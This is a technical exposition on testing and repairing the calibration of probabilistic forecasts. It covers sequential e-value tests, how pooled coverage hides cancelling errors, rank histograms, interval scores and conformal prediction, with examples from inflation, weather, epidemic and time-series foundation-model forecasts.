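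Waiting until a fixed date to evaluate a model can hide miscalibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to evaluate a new model after one year. If the forecasts are biased one way for six months and the other way for the next six, they can look well calibrated over the full year.

Their solution uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so a large one is evidence against calibration. It has a natural interpretation as the result of a bet. Suppose a sceptic suspects that a 95% band really covers 90%, and starts with 1 unit of money. Each hit multiplies the money by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, and each miss multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, or 2. If the true coverage is 95%, the expected multiplier is

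$$0.95\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}+0.05\times\frac{0.10}{0.05} = 1$$

If the forecaster is calibrated, the sceptic cannot expect to gain from betting against it, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the sceptic's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An analyst can therefore check after every forecast and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20.

This freedom requires more data. After 100 independent bands with 10 misses, Kupiec's test is significant, but the sceptic has 7.9 units, short of 20. If misses continued at the same rate, the sceptic would reach 20 units after about 145 bands.

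Arnold and colleagues test whole forecast distributions instead of a single band. For each outcome, they record the share of the forecast distribution that lies below it. If the forecasts are calibrated, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the distributions are too narrow, too many shares fall near 0 and 1. They bet on the pattern that best fits the past shares, so the analyst doesn't have to guess in advance how the forecasts are miscalibrated.

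For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, an analyst can divide the series into $h$ subsamples, as Diebold and colleagues did, run a separate bet on each and average the money held. The average is a valid e-value on a fixed date, but Ville's inequality no longer applies to it directly. To be free to stop at any time, the analyst has to average the highest amount reached in each subsample and compare that average with a threshold $e\ln h$ times higher. For monthly forecasts 12 months ahead, this raises the threshold at the 1% level from 100 to about 675.

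### Sequential tests of inflation forecasts

Grob and colleagues applied this method to nine models that forecast consumer price inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They fitted each model to the first 40% of the data and then updated it every month. This left up to 470 monthly forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area. For comparison, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks once, over the whole sample, whether the shares are uniform.

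The two methods often disagreed, even one month ahead, where there is no overlap. The table shows results for a dynamic factor model, which summarises about 20 economic series in a few common trends, and for a random forest that forecasts a whole distribution.

| One-month forecasts | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Approximate e-value reached |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model, United States | 0.97 | 10,000 |
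| Factor model, euro area | 0.82 | 10 million |
| Random forest, United States | Near 0 | $10^{14}$ |
| Random forest, euro area | 0.004 | 100 |

The American factor model's distributions were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. These errors cancelled out, so the full sample looked almost perfectly uniform. In the euro area, the same model appeared calibrated until late 2022, when its e-value began to rise sharply because the distributions had become too narrow.

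An e-value can fall while forecasts remain miscalibrated. When the American forecasts changed from too wide to too narrow, the e-value fell because the method was still betting that they were too wide.

Three Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together, were over-confident in most regions and at most horizons. Their e-values rose steeply in the United States during the 2008–2009 financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge of 2021–2022. Grob and colleagues call simpler benchmarks surprisingly well calibrated, which is too generous for the United States, where their own tests found notable miscalibration one month ahead in both the no-change forecast and a simple autoregression.

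The study covers 108 combinations of model, horizon and region. Even if every model were calibrated, about one combination could pass a 1% threshold by chance. An e-value of 100 for one model is therefore modest evidence, while 10 million is hard to dismiss.

The sequential test loses power at longer horizons. In the euro area, a 12-month horizon leaves fewer than 15 forecasts in each of the 12 subsamples, and the method uses some of these to set its bets, so a flat e-value is weak evidence of good calibration. For the American no-change forecast at longer horizons, the e-values gave little evidence of a fault, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.005. The sequential test may have missed a real fault, but those p-values are valid only if the cases are independent, and they can be far too small when forecasts overlap.

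## What correct average coverage can hide

Even over thousands of independent cases, 95% coverage does not show that a forecaster's bands are right, because faults in some forecasts can offset faults in others. Suppose half the forecasts are for short lead times and half for long ones. If the bands contain every observation at short lead times and 90% at long ones, overall coverage is 95%. But a user who relies on the long-lead forecasts sees misses 10% of the time, twice the expected 5%.

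### How faults cancel

Coverage errors are likely to cancel out when a forecaster uses the same band width for every forecast. If demand follows a random walk with hourly normal steps of variance 1, an ideal forecast's error has a standard deviation of 1 unit one hour ahead and 3 units nine hours ahead. A band extending 4.93 units either side of the forecast contains practically every observation one hour ahead and 90% of them nine hours ahead.

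Coverage that is too high in calm periods can offset coverage that is too low in stormy ones in the same way. If the lead time is fixed but errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit in calm weeks and 3 units in stormy weeks, the same band again covers 100% of outcomes in calm weeks and 90% in stormy weeks. Nearly all the misses then come in stormy weeks, when the operator most needs a reliable band.

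Coverage can also be correct on average because excess spread offsets a bias. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, every forecast is 0.68 units too low, and the spread is 1.16. The two-standard-deviation band then runs from 3 units below the centre of the outcomes to 1.64 above it, and contains 95% of outcomes. But about 97% of the misses are above the band, so an operator who holds reserves up to the upper limit runs short on 5% of days instead of the planned 2.5%.

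The remedy is to check conditional coverage, the coverage within a group of similar cases, such as one lead time, season or range of forecast values. Smaller groups provide less evidence. Also, if the analyst tests ten independent groups at the 5% level, a perfect forecaster has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test.

The analyst also has to form the groups from information available at the time of the forecast. Even a perfect 95% band covers only 75% of observations in the tenth of days on which demand most exceeded its forecast, because the analyst has selected those days for their large errors.

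### Rank histograms and the probability integral transform

A count of hits shows only how many observations fell inside the band, while a rank histogram shows how often they fell at each position among the ensemble members. For each observation, the analyst sorts the $M$ members of the ensemble from lowest to highest and notes the observation's rank, from 1 (below every member) to $M+1$ (above every member). In the noon example, the sorted forecasts are 99, 101, 103 and 105, and demand was 106, so the rank is 5.

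If the members and the observation are exchangeable, each rank has probability $1/(M+1)$ and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. A chi-square test measures the departure from flatness. With $n_j$ cases at rank $j$ and $N$ cases in all, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M+1}\frac{\left(n_j - \frac{N}{M+1}\right)^2}{\frac{N}{M+1}}$$

For example, 100 four-member ensembles should give about 20 cases at each rank. Counts of 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30 give a chi-squared statistic of 17.5, well above the 5% critical value of 9.49 for five ranks. That critical value assumes independent cases, so overlapping forecasts can fail the test by chance far more than 5% of the time.

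For a forecast that is a full probability distribution, the equivalent is a histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT). This is the share of the distribution at or below the observation, which Arnold and colleagues used in their sequential tests:

$$u = F(y)$$

Here $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. If the noon forecast were a normal distribution with mean 102 and standard deviation 2.58, demand of 106 would have a PIT of 0.94. As in those tests, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated and their distributions are continuous. A band from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile contains the observation when $u$ is between 0.025 and 0.975. The band's coverage is therefore the share of PIT values in that range, and PIT histograms with many different shapes can have the same share.

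Forecasters usually read both histograms by their shape. A slope suggests bias, because observations fall too often towards one end of the forecasts. A U shape suggests too little spread, because too many observations fall at or beyond the extremes. A dome suggests too much spread.

These readings can be wrong. If forecasts are too high in winter and too low in summer, observations pile up at both ends of the histogram, making it U-shaped even if the spread is correct. Lagged ensembles can also produce a U shape, for a different reason. The range of four ideal forecasts of a random walk contains only 45% of observations, as shown earlier, so each end of the histogram receives 27.5% of cases instead of 20%.

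A flat rank histogram can also mislead. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, produced one from a mixture of forecasts, some too high, some too low and some with too much spread. The biased forecasts put too many observations at the ends of the histogram, the over-wide ones put too many in the middle, and these effects cancelled out.

Such faults can nearly cancel. Suppose the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third of forecasts have a mean of 0.5, a third have a mean of −0.5, and a third have the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3.

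| | Biased forecasts | Over-wide forecasts | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% bands | 92.1% | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| Coverage of 50% bands | 44.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% |
| Outcomes below the 10% quantile | 12.7% | 4.8% | 10.1% |

No forecast in the mixture is right, but detecting the fault from overall coverage of the 95% bands would take over 10,000 independent cases.

### Ensembles that pass both tests and are still wrong

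Dirkson and Buehner show that a match between spread and error can hide similar cancellation. They use the variance of one member over the whole series of cases, $\sigma_x^2$, which they call the climatological variance. It includes changes between cold and warm days, so it is usually much larger than the variance within an ensemble on a single day. The same variance for the truth is $\sigma_y^2$. The covariance between two members is $C_{xx}$, the covariance between a member and the truth is $C_{xy}$, and the long-run means of a member and the truth are $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$.

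The expected variance within an ensemble is $\sigma_x^2 - C_{xx}$, because variation common to the members does not separate them. The expected squared error of a very large ensemble's mean is $\sigma_y^2 + C_{xx} - 2C_{xy} + (\mu_x-\mu_y)^2$. Subtracting the second from the first, with the usual correction for ensemble size, gives

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{M+1}{M}s^2 - (y-\bar{x})^2\right] = (\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2) - 2\,(C_{xx}-C_{xy}) - (\mu_x-\mu_y)^2$$

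The expected difference between spread and error is the bias in climatological variance, minus twice the bias in covariance, minus the squared mean bias. If the members and the truth are exchangeable, all three biases are zero, and spread and error match. But they also match when the biases are nonzero and the three terms cancel.

In their second and third experiments, Dirkson and Buehner removed the mean bias and made the other two terms cancel. Each experiment simulated 100,000 forecasts from a 50-member ensemble. The table compares both experiments with a perfect ensemble that has the same correlation of 0.9 between each member and the truth.

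| | Perfect ensemble | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological variance of a member (truth: 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Covariance between two members | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Covariance between a member and the truth | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Expected variance within the ensemble | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Expected squared error of a very large ensemble's mean | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

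In the second experiment, the members vary four times as much as the truth over the series, and the squared error is seven times that of a perfect ensemble. But the spread still matches the error, and the rank histogram is flat. The histogram doesn't reveal the problem because the observation's rank depends only on the differences between the observation and the members. When all the variables are jointly normal, a matched spread and zero mean bias give those differences the same distribution as in a perfect ensemble.

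The fault appears when cases are grouped by forecast. In the second experiment, the truth averages only 0.55 times as far from its long-run mean as the ensemble mean does. With a very large ensemble, the two-standard-deviation band covers about 99% of outcomes when the ensemble mean is 3, but only 14% when it is 4. The ensemble mean is above 4 or below -4 in about 3% of cases, so the band can miss the outcome in most of those cases and still cover 95% overall.

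This matters most to users who need warnings of extremes. The truth exceeds 1.64 in 5% of cases. The ensemble members exceed it 21% of the time in the second experiment, about four times too often, and less than 2% of the time in the third, where they vary too little.

A diagnosis of underdispersion can also be wrong. Dirkson and Buehner re-examined a simulated ensemble from earlier studies in which the members have twice the truth's standard deviation and the right correlations. The variance within the ensemble is 0.4 and the squared error of its mean is 1, so the spread looks too small, and the histogram is U-shaped. But the forecasts are actually too extreme. Halving each member's distance from the long-run mean reduces both figures to 0.1, whereas adding noise to the members would make spread and error match but leave the mean as inaccurate as before. The correct repair therefore makes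 the spread smaller, although a U-shaped histogram is usually taken to mean that it should be larger.

Dirkson and Buehner tested whether this cancellation occurs in practice, using Canada's 20-member operational global ensemble. They compared its five-day forecasts of temperature at 925 hectopascals, roughly 750 metres up, with the weather service's own estimates of the actual temperatures over North America for two summer months. In the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied substantially more over the period than the actual temperatures did. The covariance bias offset this excess variation, so once the researchers removed a warm bias, spread matched error and the rank histogram, which had sloped, became roughly flat. The ensemble still forecast the warmest 5% of temperatures too often.

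This example can't show how common the problem is, because the region was chosen for showing the effect and two months contain few independent weather patterns. It does show that an operational ensemble can have this fault and still pass the standard tests.

Dirkson and Buehner propose reporting three statistics for each location and lead time instead of one comparison of spread and error:

- the mean bias, $\mu_x-\mu_y$
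- the climatological variance bias, $\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2$
- the predictability bias, which is the correlation between two members minus the correlation between a member and the truth

All three should be zero. In the second experiment they are 0, 3 and −0.075, so the fault is obvious. As with the spread-error ratio, an analyst who uses measurements has to subtract the variance of the measurement errors. The three statistics describe only means, variances and correlations, which is enough for jointly normal variables but not for a quantity such as rainfall. They are also reliable only if the biases stay constant over the period, so an ensemble that is too warm one month and too cold the next could still pass.

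### Pooled errors in time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is trained on many series and can forecast a new one without retraining. These models usually predict several quantiles for each lead time. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares 14 of them on 55 dataset configurations and measures how much error is hidden when an analyst pools the results.

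Let $p_h(\tau)$ be the share of outcomes at lead time $h$ that fall at or below the predicted $\tau$ quantile, which should equal $\tau$. With $H$ lead times, the pooled and per-lead errors at one quantile level are

$$\left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}p_h(\tau)-\tau\right| \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|p_h(\tau)-\tau\right|$$

The paper averages both the pooled error and the per-lead error over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. In the pooled error, an excess at one lead time can offset a shortfall at another. The per-lead error prevents this by taking absolute values before averaging across lead times.

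A third measure, the conditional error, also separates cases by the value of the predicted quantile. For example, among all the days on which a model puts the 10% quantile of demand near 90 units, demand should fall below that value on 10%. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so the errors always have the order

$$\text{pooled} \leq \text{per-lead} \leq \text{conditional}$$

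The table shows average errors, in percentage points, for five of the models. For each dataset, the last column uses the lead time with the largest conditional error.

| Model | Pooled | Per-lead | Conditional | Conditional, worst lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 19.1 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 21.6 |
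| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 26.3 |

On average across the models, the per-lead error was 40% larger than the pooled error. Sundial had the largest error on every measure, and its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. The pooled error is less informative for ranking the better models, since Moirai-Large had a smaller pooled error than TiRex but a larger conditional error.

Part of these increases is sampling noise, because dividing a dataset into smaller groups produces larger apparent errors even if coverage is the same in every group. For TiRex, noise accounts for about half of the increase from per-lead to conditional error. The paper therefore tests each increase against simulated data with no real differences between groups. Chance alone would make the increase significant at the 5% level for about 5% of model–dataset pairs. On datasets with at least two series, the increase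 from pooled to per-lead error was significant for 82% of pairs, and the further increase to conditional error was significant for 65%.

For hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a pooled coverage error of only 0.8 percentage points, which looked almost perfect. Its per-lead error was 9.8 points because coverage rose and fell with the hour of the day, with errors of up to 38 points. Someone planning for the same hour each day would face that hour's full error.

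In hourly pollution data, the same model's errors depended on the value it forecast. When it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Other models erred in the opposite direction at low values. For example, when Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, meaning low speeds, in five-minute Seattle traffic data, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. In both cases the forecasts were too extreme, as in Dirkson and Buehner's second experiment.

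The paper estimates the conditional measure by fitting a curve that assumes coverage never falls as the predicted value rises. This detects forecasts that are too extreme but can miss those that are too close to the average. Repeated values can also make a perfect forecast appear to have a large error. For example, solar power at night is always zero, so a perfect forecast sets every quantile to zero, and every outcome counts as at or below the 10% quantile.

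In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested five foundation models on six datasets, ranging from glucose readings to patent counts, and found pooled errors close to or below 5 percentage points on all but the patent data. On the other five datasets, the models showed no general tendency to be over-confident or under-confident and were better calibrated than two older methods.

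The two studies differ mostly in what they measure. Both tested TiRex and versions of Chronos-Bolt, whose average pooled errors in the 2026 paper were also about 5 points. Adler and colleagues examined lead times and found that errors on three datasets stayed near or below 5 points even 64 steps ahead. A small pooled error therefore does not always hide larger errors that cancel across lead times. But they did not group cases by predicted value, so their results do not show whether the forecasts were too extreme.

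They did find over-confidence in all the models they tested on long forecasts built in stages, where a model uses its own earlier forecasts as input. With stages of 16 or 32 steps, the average coverage of one common method's intervals was often more than 15 points too low.

Pooling can also hide differences between datasets. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) report in *t0* that outcomes fell below their model's predicted median 50.0% of the time when they pooled all forecast steps, but large datasets dominated the pooled figures. When they weighted every dataset equally, all the quantiles from 20% upwards were too low by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

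Their results also show that good coverage at one level does not guarantee good coverage at another. The model's 80% band covered 78.4% of outcomes, but its software returned the 10% and 90% quantiles when a user asked for more extreme ones. A user who requested a 98% band would therefore have received the 80% band, with the same 78.4% coverage.

### Epidemic forecasts that fail during surges

The COVID-19 pandemic left a large public record of forecasting failures clustered in time. From 2020, research teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into an ensemble that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases one to four weeks ahead in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024).

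Average coverage of the COVID-19 case forecasts was poor. Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level, and some teams' covered as little as 23%. The forecasts did even worse than these averages when cases were rising, with coverage below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. When the winter wave began in November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals contained the reported case counts in fewer than half of states and territories. In the last set of forecasts before the CDC stopped publishing them in December 2021, reported cases were outside the 95% interval in most places at every lead time.

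Coverage would drop somewhat during growth phases even with perfect forecasts, because analysts identify those phases partly from the outcomes. This selection effect is unlikely to explain coverage below 50%, though, since a wave lasts many weeks and forecasters could see the growth after the first few. But the number of locations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A new variant raises cases in many states at once, so 50 misses in one week may reflect a single unexpected event.

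Influenza forecasts show a milder version of the pattern. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the coverage of an American ensemble's 95% intervals fell from 90% one week ahead to 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and from 86% to 78% in the second. As hospital admissions rose rapidly and then peaked in late 2022, only one model had coverage above 80%.

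Forecasts of respiratory disease in England are a better example of a good average hiding a failure. According to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the 90% intervals often had close to 90% coverage across several diseases. For influenza, coverage was usually above 90%, but it dropped in mid-November when admissions rose earlier than expected. Those weeks matter more than the rest of the season to a hospital deciding when to open extra beds.

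### Equal coverage from bands of different widths

The long-run distribution, the calibrated but uninformative forecast described earlier, can pass all of these tests. Consider a series in which each value is 90% of the previous one plus a normal shock with variance 1. Its long-run standard deviation is 2.29. A forecaster who knows the latest value can achieve 95% coverage with a band that extends 1.96 units either side of the best forecast. Someone who always issues the long-run distribution needs a band that extends 4.50 units either side of the mean to achieve the same coverage.

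The long-run forecast also has a flat PIT histogram and correct coverage at every lead time. Its conditional error is zero too, because its quantiles never change, so grouping cases by quantile value puts them all in one group. Members drawn independently from the long-run distribution would also pass Dirkson and Buehner's three tests, since they would have zero correlation with each other and with the truth.

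Grouping cases by the latest observation shows where the forecast fails. If the current value is two long-run standard deviations above the mean, the next value falls inside the long-run band only 64% of the time. But an analyst would have to think of the right variable to group by. A more general approach is to score the band's width and misses together.

The interval score does this. For a band from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

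$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the width, and the others penalise a miss in proportion to its distance from the band. For a 95% band, $2/\alpha$ is 40. If demand at noon is 106, a band from 97 to 107 scores 10, while a band of the same width from 95 to 105 scores 50.

A forecaster can't expect to gain by widening or narrowing a correct band, because of the size of the penalty. Raising the upper limit slightly always adds the same amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty, by $2/\alpha$ times that amount, only when the outcome is above the limit. These effects balance on average when the chance of exceeding the limit is $\alpha/2$, or 2.5% for a 95% band. The same is true of the lower limit, so the expected score is lowest for the band between the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

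The table compares two pairs of bands: the pair just described and a pair for the calm and stormy weeks. In the second pair, one forecaster adjusts the width to the conditions and the other always extends the band by 4.93 units.

| Band | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the latest value | 95% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Long-run distribution | 95% | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Width follows the conditions | 95% | 7.8 | 9.4 |
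| Same width every week | 95% | 9.9 | 12.4 |

Coverage does not distinguish the two bands in either pair, but the more informative band scores clearly better. In the second pair, the fixed band is wider on average and misses by more in stormy weeks.

Epidemic forecasters use an extension called the weighted interval score, which combines several quantiles. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, define it for quantiles $q_1, \dots, q_K$ at levels $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ as

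$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}2\left(\mathbf{1}\{y\leq q_k\}-\tau_k\right)(q_k-y)$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y\leq q_k\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. For the two ends of a single band, this equals the interval score multiplied by $\alpha/2$. On this measure, Lopez and colleagues found that only seven teams' state-level forecasts beat a simple baseline centred on the latest week's case count.

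A score mixes calibration with accuracy, so it cannot replace a coverage check. Adler and colleagues found that a closely related score, the weighted quantile loss, largely followed the size of the point forecasts' errors. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had the best score on their glucose data, although it was not the best calibrated model.

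## Correcting a band that fails and checking it again

A forecaster can often correct a faulty band by using the errors of past forecasts, without changing the forecasting model. The corrections range from subtracting an average error to modelling how the size of the errors changes over time. Each correction needs past errors from the same lead time, and a fair test of it needs later forecasts that were not used in the correction.

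### Removing the bias first

To remove a mean bias, the forecaster averages the past errors (observation minus forecast) at one lead time and adds that average to each new forecast. Suppose 36 independent forecasts of noon demand were 1.5 units too low on average, and their errors had a standard deviation of 3 units. The standard error of the average is 0.5 units, so the bias is probably real, and the forecaster adds 1.5 units to the next forecast.

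The estimated correction also has an error. If it is estimated from $n$ independent past errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, it replaces a squared bias of $b^2$ with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, so it helps only if the bias is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 units here. For overlapping forecasts, $n$ is the effective number of cases. A constant correction also assumes that the bias stays the same all year.

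Some forecasters widen the band instead. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and every forecast is 1 unit below the true mean of demand. The table compares the two repairs. Its last column gives the forecast probability that demand falls at least 2.5 units below its true mean. The true probability is 0.6%.

| Repair | Coverage | Width | Average interval score | Forecast probability of very low demand |
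|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 3.9 | 7.5 | 6.7% |
| Widen the distribution | 95% | 5.3 | 6.1 | 13% |
| Remove the bias | 95% | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.6% |

Widening the band restores the coverage and improves the score, but the band is then 35% wider than it needs to be, and nearly all the misses are above it. Widening also doubles a probability that was already ten times too high.

Widening the band can do similar harm when the forecasts are too extreme, as in the simulated ensemble that Dirkson and Buehner re-examined. Its members exceeded a threshold about 21% of the time, while the true values did so 5% of the time. Adding enough noise to make the spread match the error would raise the members' rate to 22%, while halving their distance from the long-run mean would lower it to 5%.

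### Multiplying the spread by a factor

After removing the bias, the forecaster can rescale the spread. For each lead time, the factor that makes the average variance match the mean squared error is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{x}_t)^2}{\sum_t s_t^2}}$$

and the new band extends $2ks$ either side of the mean. Matching the averages does not guarantee 95% coverage, because the spread of a small ensemble varies by chance. For four exchangeable normal members, $k$ is 1.12 and coverage rises only from 83% to 86%. The forecaster can instead divide each past error by its spread and choose the multiple that 95% of these ratios do not exceed.

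Neither method works well if the spread is a poor guide to the error. For example, if two ideal forecasts of a random walk with normal steps of variance 1 are issued one and two steps ahead, the factor is 1.58, and it raises coverage from 58% to 72%. To reach 95%, the band would have to extend 18 spreads either side of the mean, or 10.1 units on average. A band of constant width around the later forecast would have to extend only 1.96 units either side.

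Multiplying the spread by a single factor also scales both its average and its changes from day to day. A factor of two, for example, doubles both. Jewson (2018), in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, calls this the "spread-inflation problem". If the day-to-day changes are mostly noise, the forecaster should raise the average but shrink the changes.

### Regressing the mean and the variance

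A regression can adjust the two separately. Weather forecasters often use a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on those of the ensemble:

$$y \sim N\left(a+b\,\bar{x},\; c+d\,s^2\right)$$

The forecaster collects past ensembles and observations for one lead time, chooses the four coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS, and applies them to each new ensemble. The corrected band is the corrected mean plus or minus 1.96 times the corrected standard deviation.

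The coefficient $a$ corrects a constant bias, and a $b$ below 1 pulls back forecasts that are too extreme. In Dirkson and Buehner's second experiment, where spread already matched error, $b$ would be about 0.55 for a very large ensemble, and the correction would cut the squared error of the mean from 0.7 to about 0.02. The coefficient $c$ adds variance that the spread omits, such as variance from news after the last forecast. If the spread is unrelated to the error, $d$ is zero and the band has a constant width.

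In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) fit this model at each location to the latest 30 days of verified observations. They use one coefficient for the ensemble mean because the ensemble members are exchangeable. A lagged ensemble needs either a separate coefficient for each lead time or the latest forecast in place of the mean. A 30-day window adapts quickly to the seasons but leaves little data for estimating four coefficients.

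Jewson's results show how much the extra coefficients can help. He used a similar regression, for the standard deviation instead of the variance, with a 51-member ECMWF ensemble to forecast daily temperature at Heathrow airport during 2002. One and two days ahead, the unadjusted spread gave worse probability forecasts than the long-run distribution of temperature. Multiplying the spread by a factor helped, but at most lead times the forecasts were still worse than those that ignored the spread and used a constant error size.

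The full regression did slightly better than the constant error size on the data used for fitting. When Jewson fitted both on one half of the year and tested them on the other, they performed almost identically. The coefficients also differed between the halves by more than sampling error seemed to explain, perhaps because of the seasons or changes to the weather model. These results come from one station and one year of an old ensemble, so they don't show that spread is useless today, but six months of data were too few to show a benefit from the more complex correction.

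### Using past errors instead of the spread

The forecaster can also discard the spread and measure past errors (outcome minus forecast) directly. For a 95% band, the forecaster adds the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the errors at one lead time to the latest forecast to get the lower and upper limits. These quantiles include the effects of news that arrives after the forecast and of mistakes that the repeated forecasts share. The method doesn't require normal errors, and it also corrects bias if the errors are not centred on zero.

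The method needs enough errors at each lead time. Krüger and Plett studied German growth forecasts with 525 different lead times and an average of only 2.5 errors at each, so they estimated the error distribution as a smooth function of lead time, assuming that errors grow with lead time and eventually level off. For a forecast made in mid-September, the resulting 80% band extends about 0.35 percentage points on either side of the current year's growth forecast and about 2 points on either side of the next year's.

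Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) look for a similar compromise in *Dual-Splitting Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting*. Mixing errors from different lead times can make bands too wide at short leads and too narrow at long ones, but treating every lead time separately leaves fewer errors in each group. Their method groups forecasts with similar patterns, then merges neighbouring lead times whose errors are alike. On data from four fields, it improved the interval score by 11% on average over existing methods they had adapted to several lead times.

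### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, which Akhtar and colleagues used for their music ratings, gets its coverage guarantee from a small correction to the quantile of past errors. It works with any forecasting model. For nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, the steps are:

1. Set aside $n$ past forecasts at the required lead time that played no part in fitting the model.
2. Compute their absolute errors and sort them from smallest to largest.
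3. Compute $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up to a whole number, and take the $k$-th smallest error.
4. Extend the band by that amount either side of the new forecast.

Suppose the operator has nine past errors for forecasts one hour ahead: 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.1, 3.8 and 5.2 units. For an 80% band, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the band extends 3.8 units, the eighth smallest error, on each side of the forecast. The 11 o'clock forecast for noon was 105, so the band runs from 101.2 to 108.8. Demand was 106, which is inside the band and counts as a hit.

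The guarantee assumes that the nine past errors and the new one are exchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it is no larger than the eighth smallest past error in at least eight cases out of ten. A 95% band needs at least 19 past errors, because with fewer, the required rank $k$ is larger than the number of past errors $n$.

This coverage is an average over all the sets of past errors that the operator might have drawn. With 19 independent errors, there is a one-in-ten chance that the band's true coverage is below 89%. With 999, it will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

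### Errors that drift

Time series often violate exchangeability. An operator might set a 95% band in calm weeks, when errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the standard deviation rises to 3 units in stormy weeks, the band's coverage falls to 49%. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) lists drift and dependence over time as the main weaknesses of split conformal bands for these models.

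Adaptive versions respond by changing the width after each hit or miss. Asch and colleagues start from the ensemble's own quantiles and extend the band by an amount $c_t$ at each end. For forecasts $\tau$ days ahead, they update it by

$$c_{t+\tau} = c_{t+\tau-1} + \eta\,(\mathrm{miss}_t-\alpha)$$

where $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and $\eta$ is the step size. For a 90% band, a miss adds $0.9\eta$ and a hit subtracts $0.1\eta$, so the width is stable when there is one miss for every nine hits. The outcome of a five-day forecast arrives five days later, so the update can affect only forecasts issued from then on.

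They prove that the miss rate over $T$ forecasts differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(R+\tau\eta)/(\eta T)$ if all forecasts and outcomes lie within a range of width $R$. The proof doesn't assume exchangeability, but the bound can be loose. If temperatures span 60 °C and the step $\eta$ is 0.5 °C, the bound after 1,000 five-day forecasts only guarantees coverage within 12.5 percentage points of the target. The five-day delay $\tau$ contributes half a point of that. A guarantee about long-run average coverage is also weak, because a forecaster can achieve 90% coverage by issuing an infinitely wide band nine times and an empty one the tenth time.

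In practice, the method did much better than the bound. Asch and colleagues applied a version that adjusts the quantile level to forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from three weather models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. The original bands for temperature and precipitation were mostly too narrow. After correction, average coverage was almost exactly on target and the CRPS hardly changed, so the extra width was not excessive. The normal regression for temperature, and a skewed version for precipitation, also generally improved coverage, but by less.

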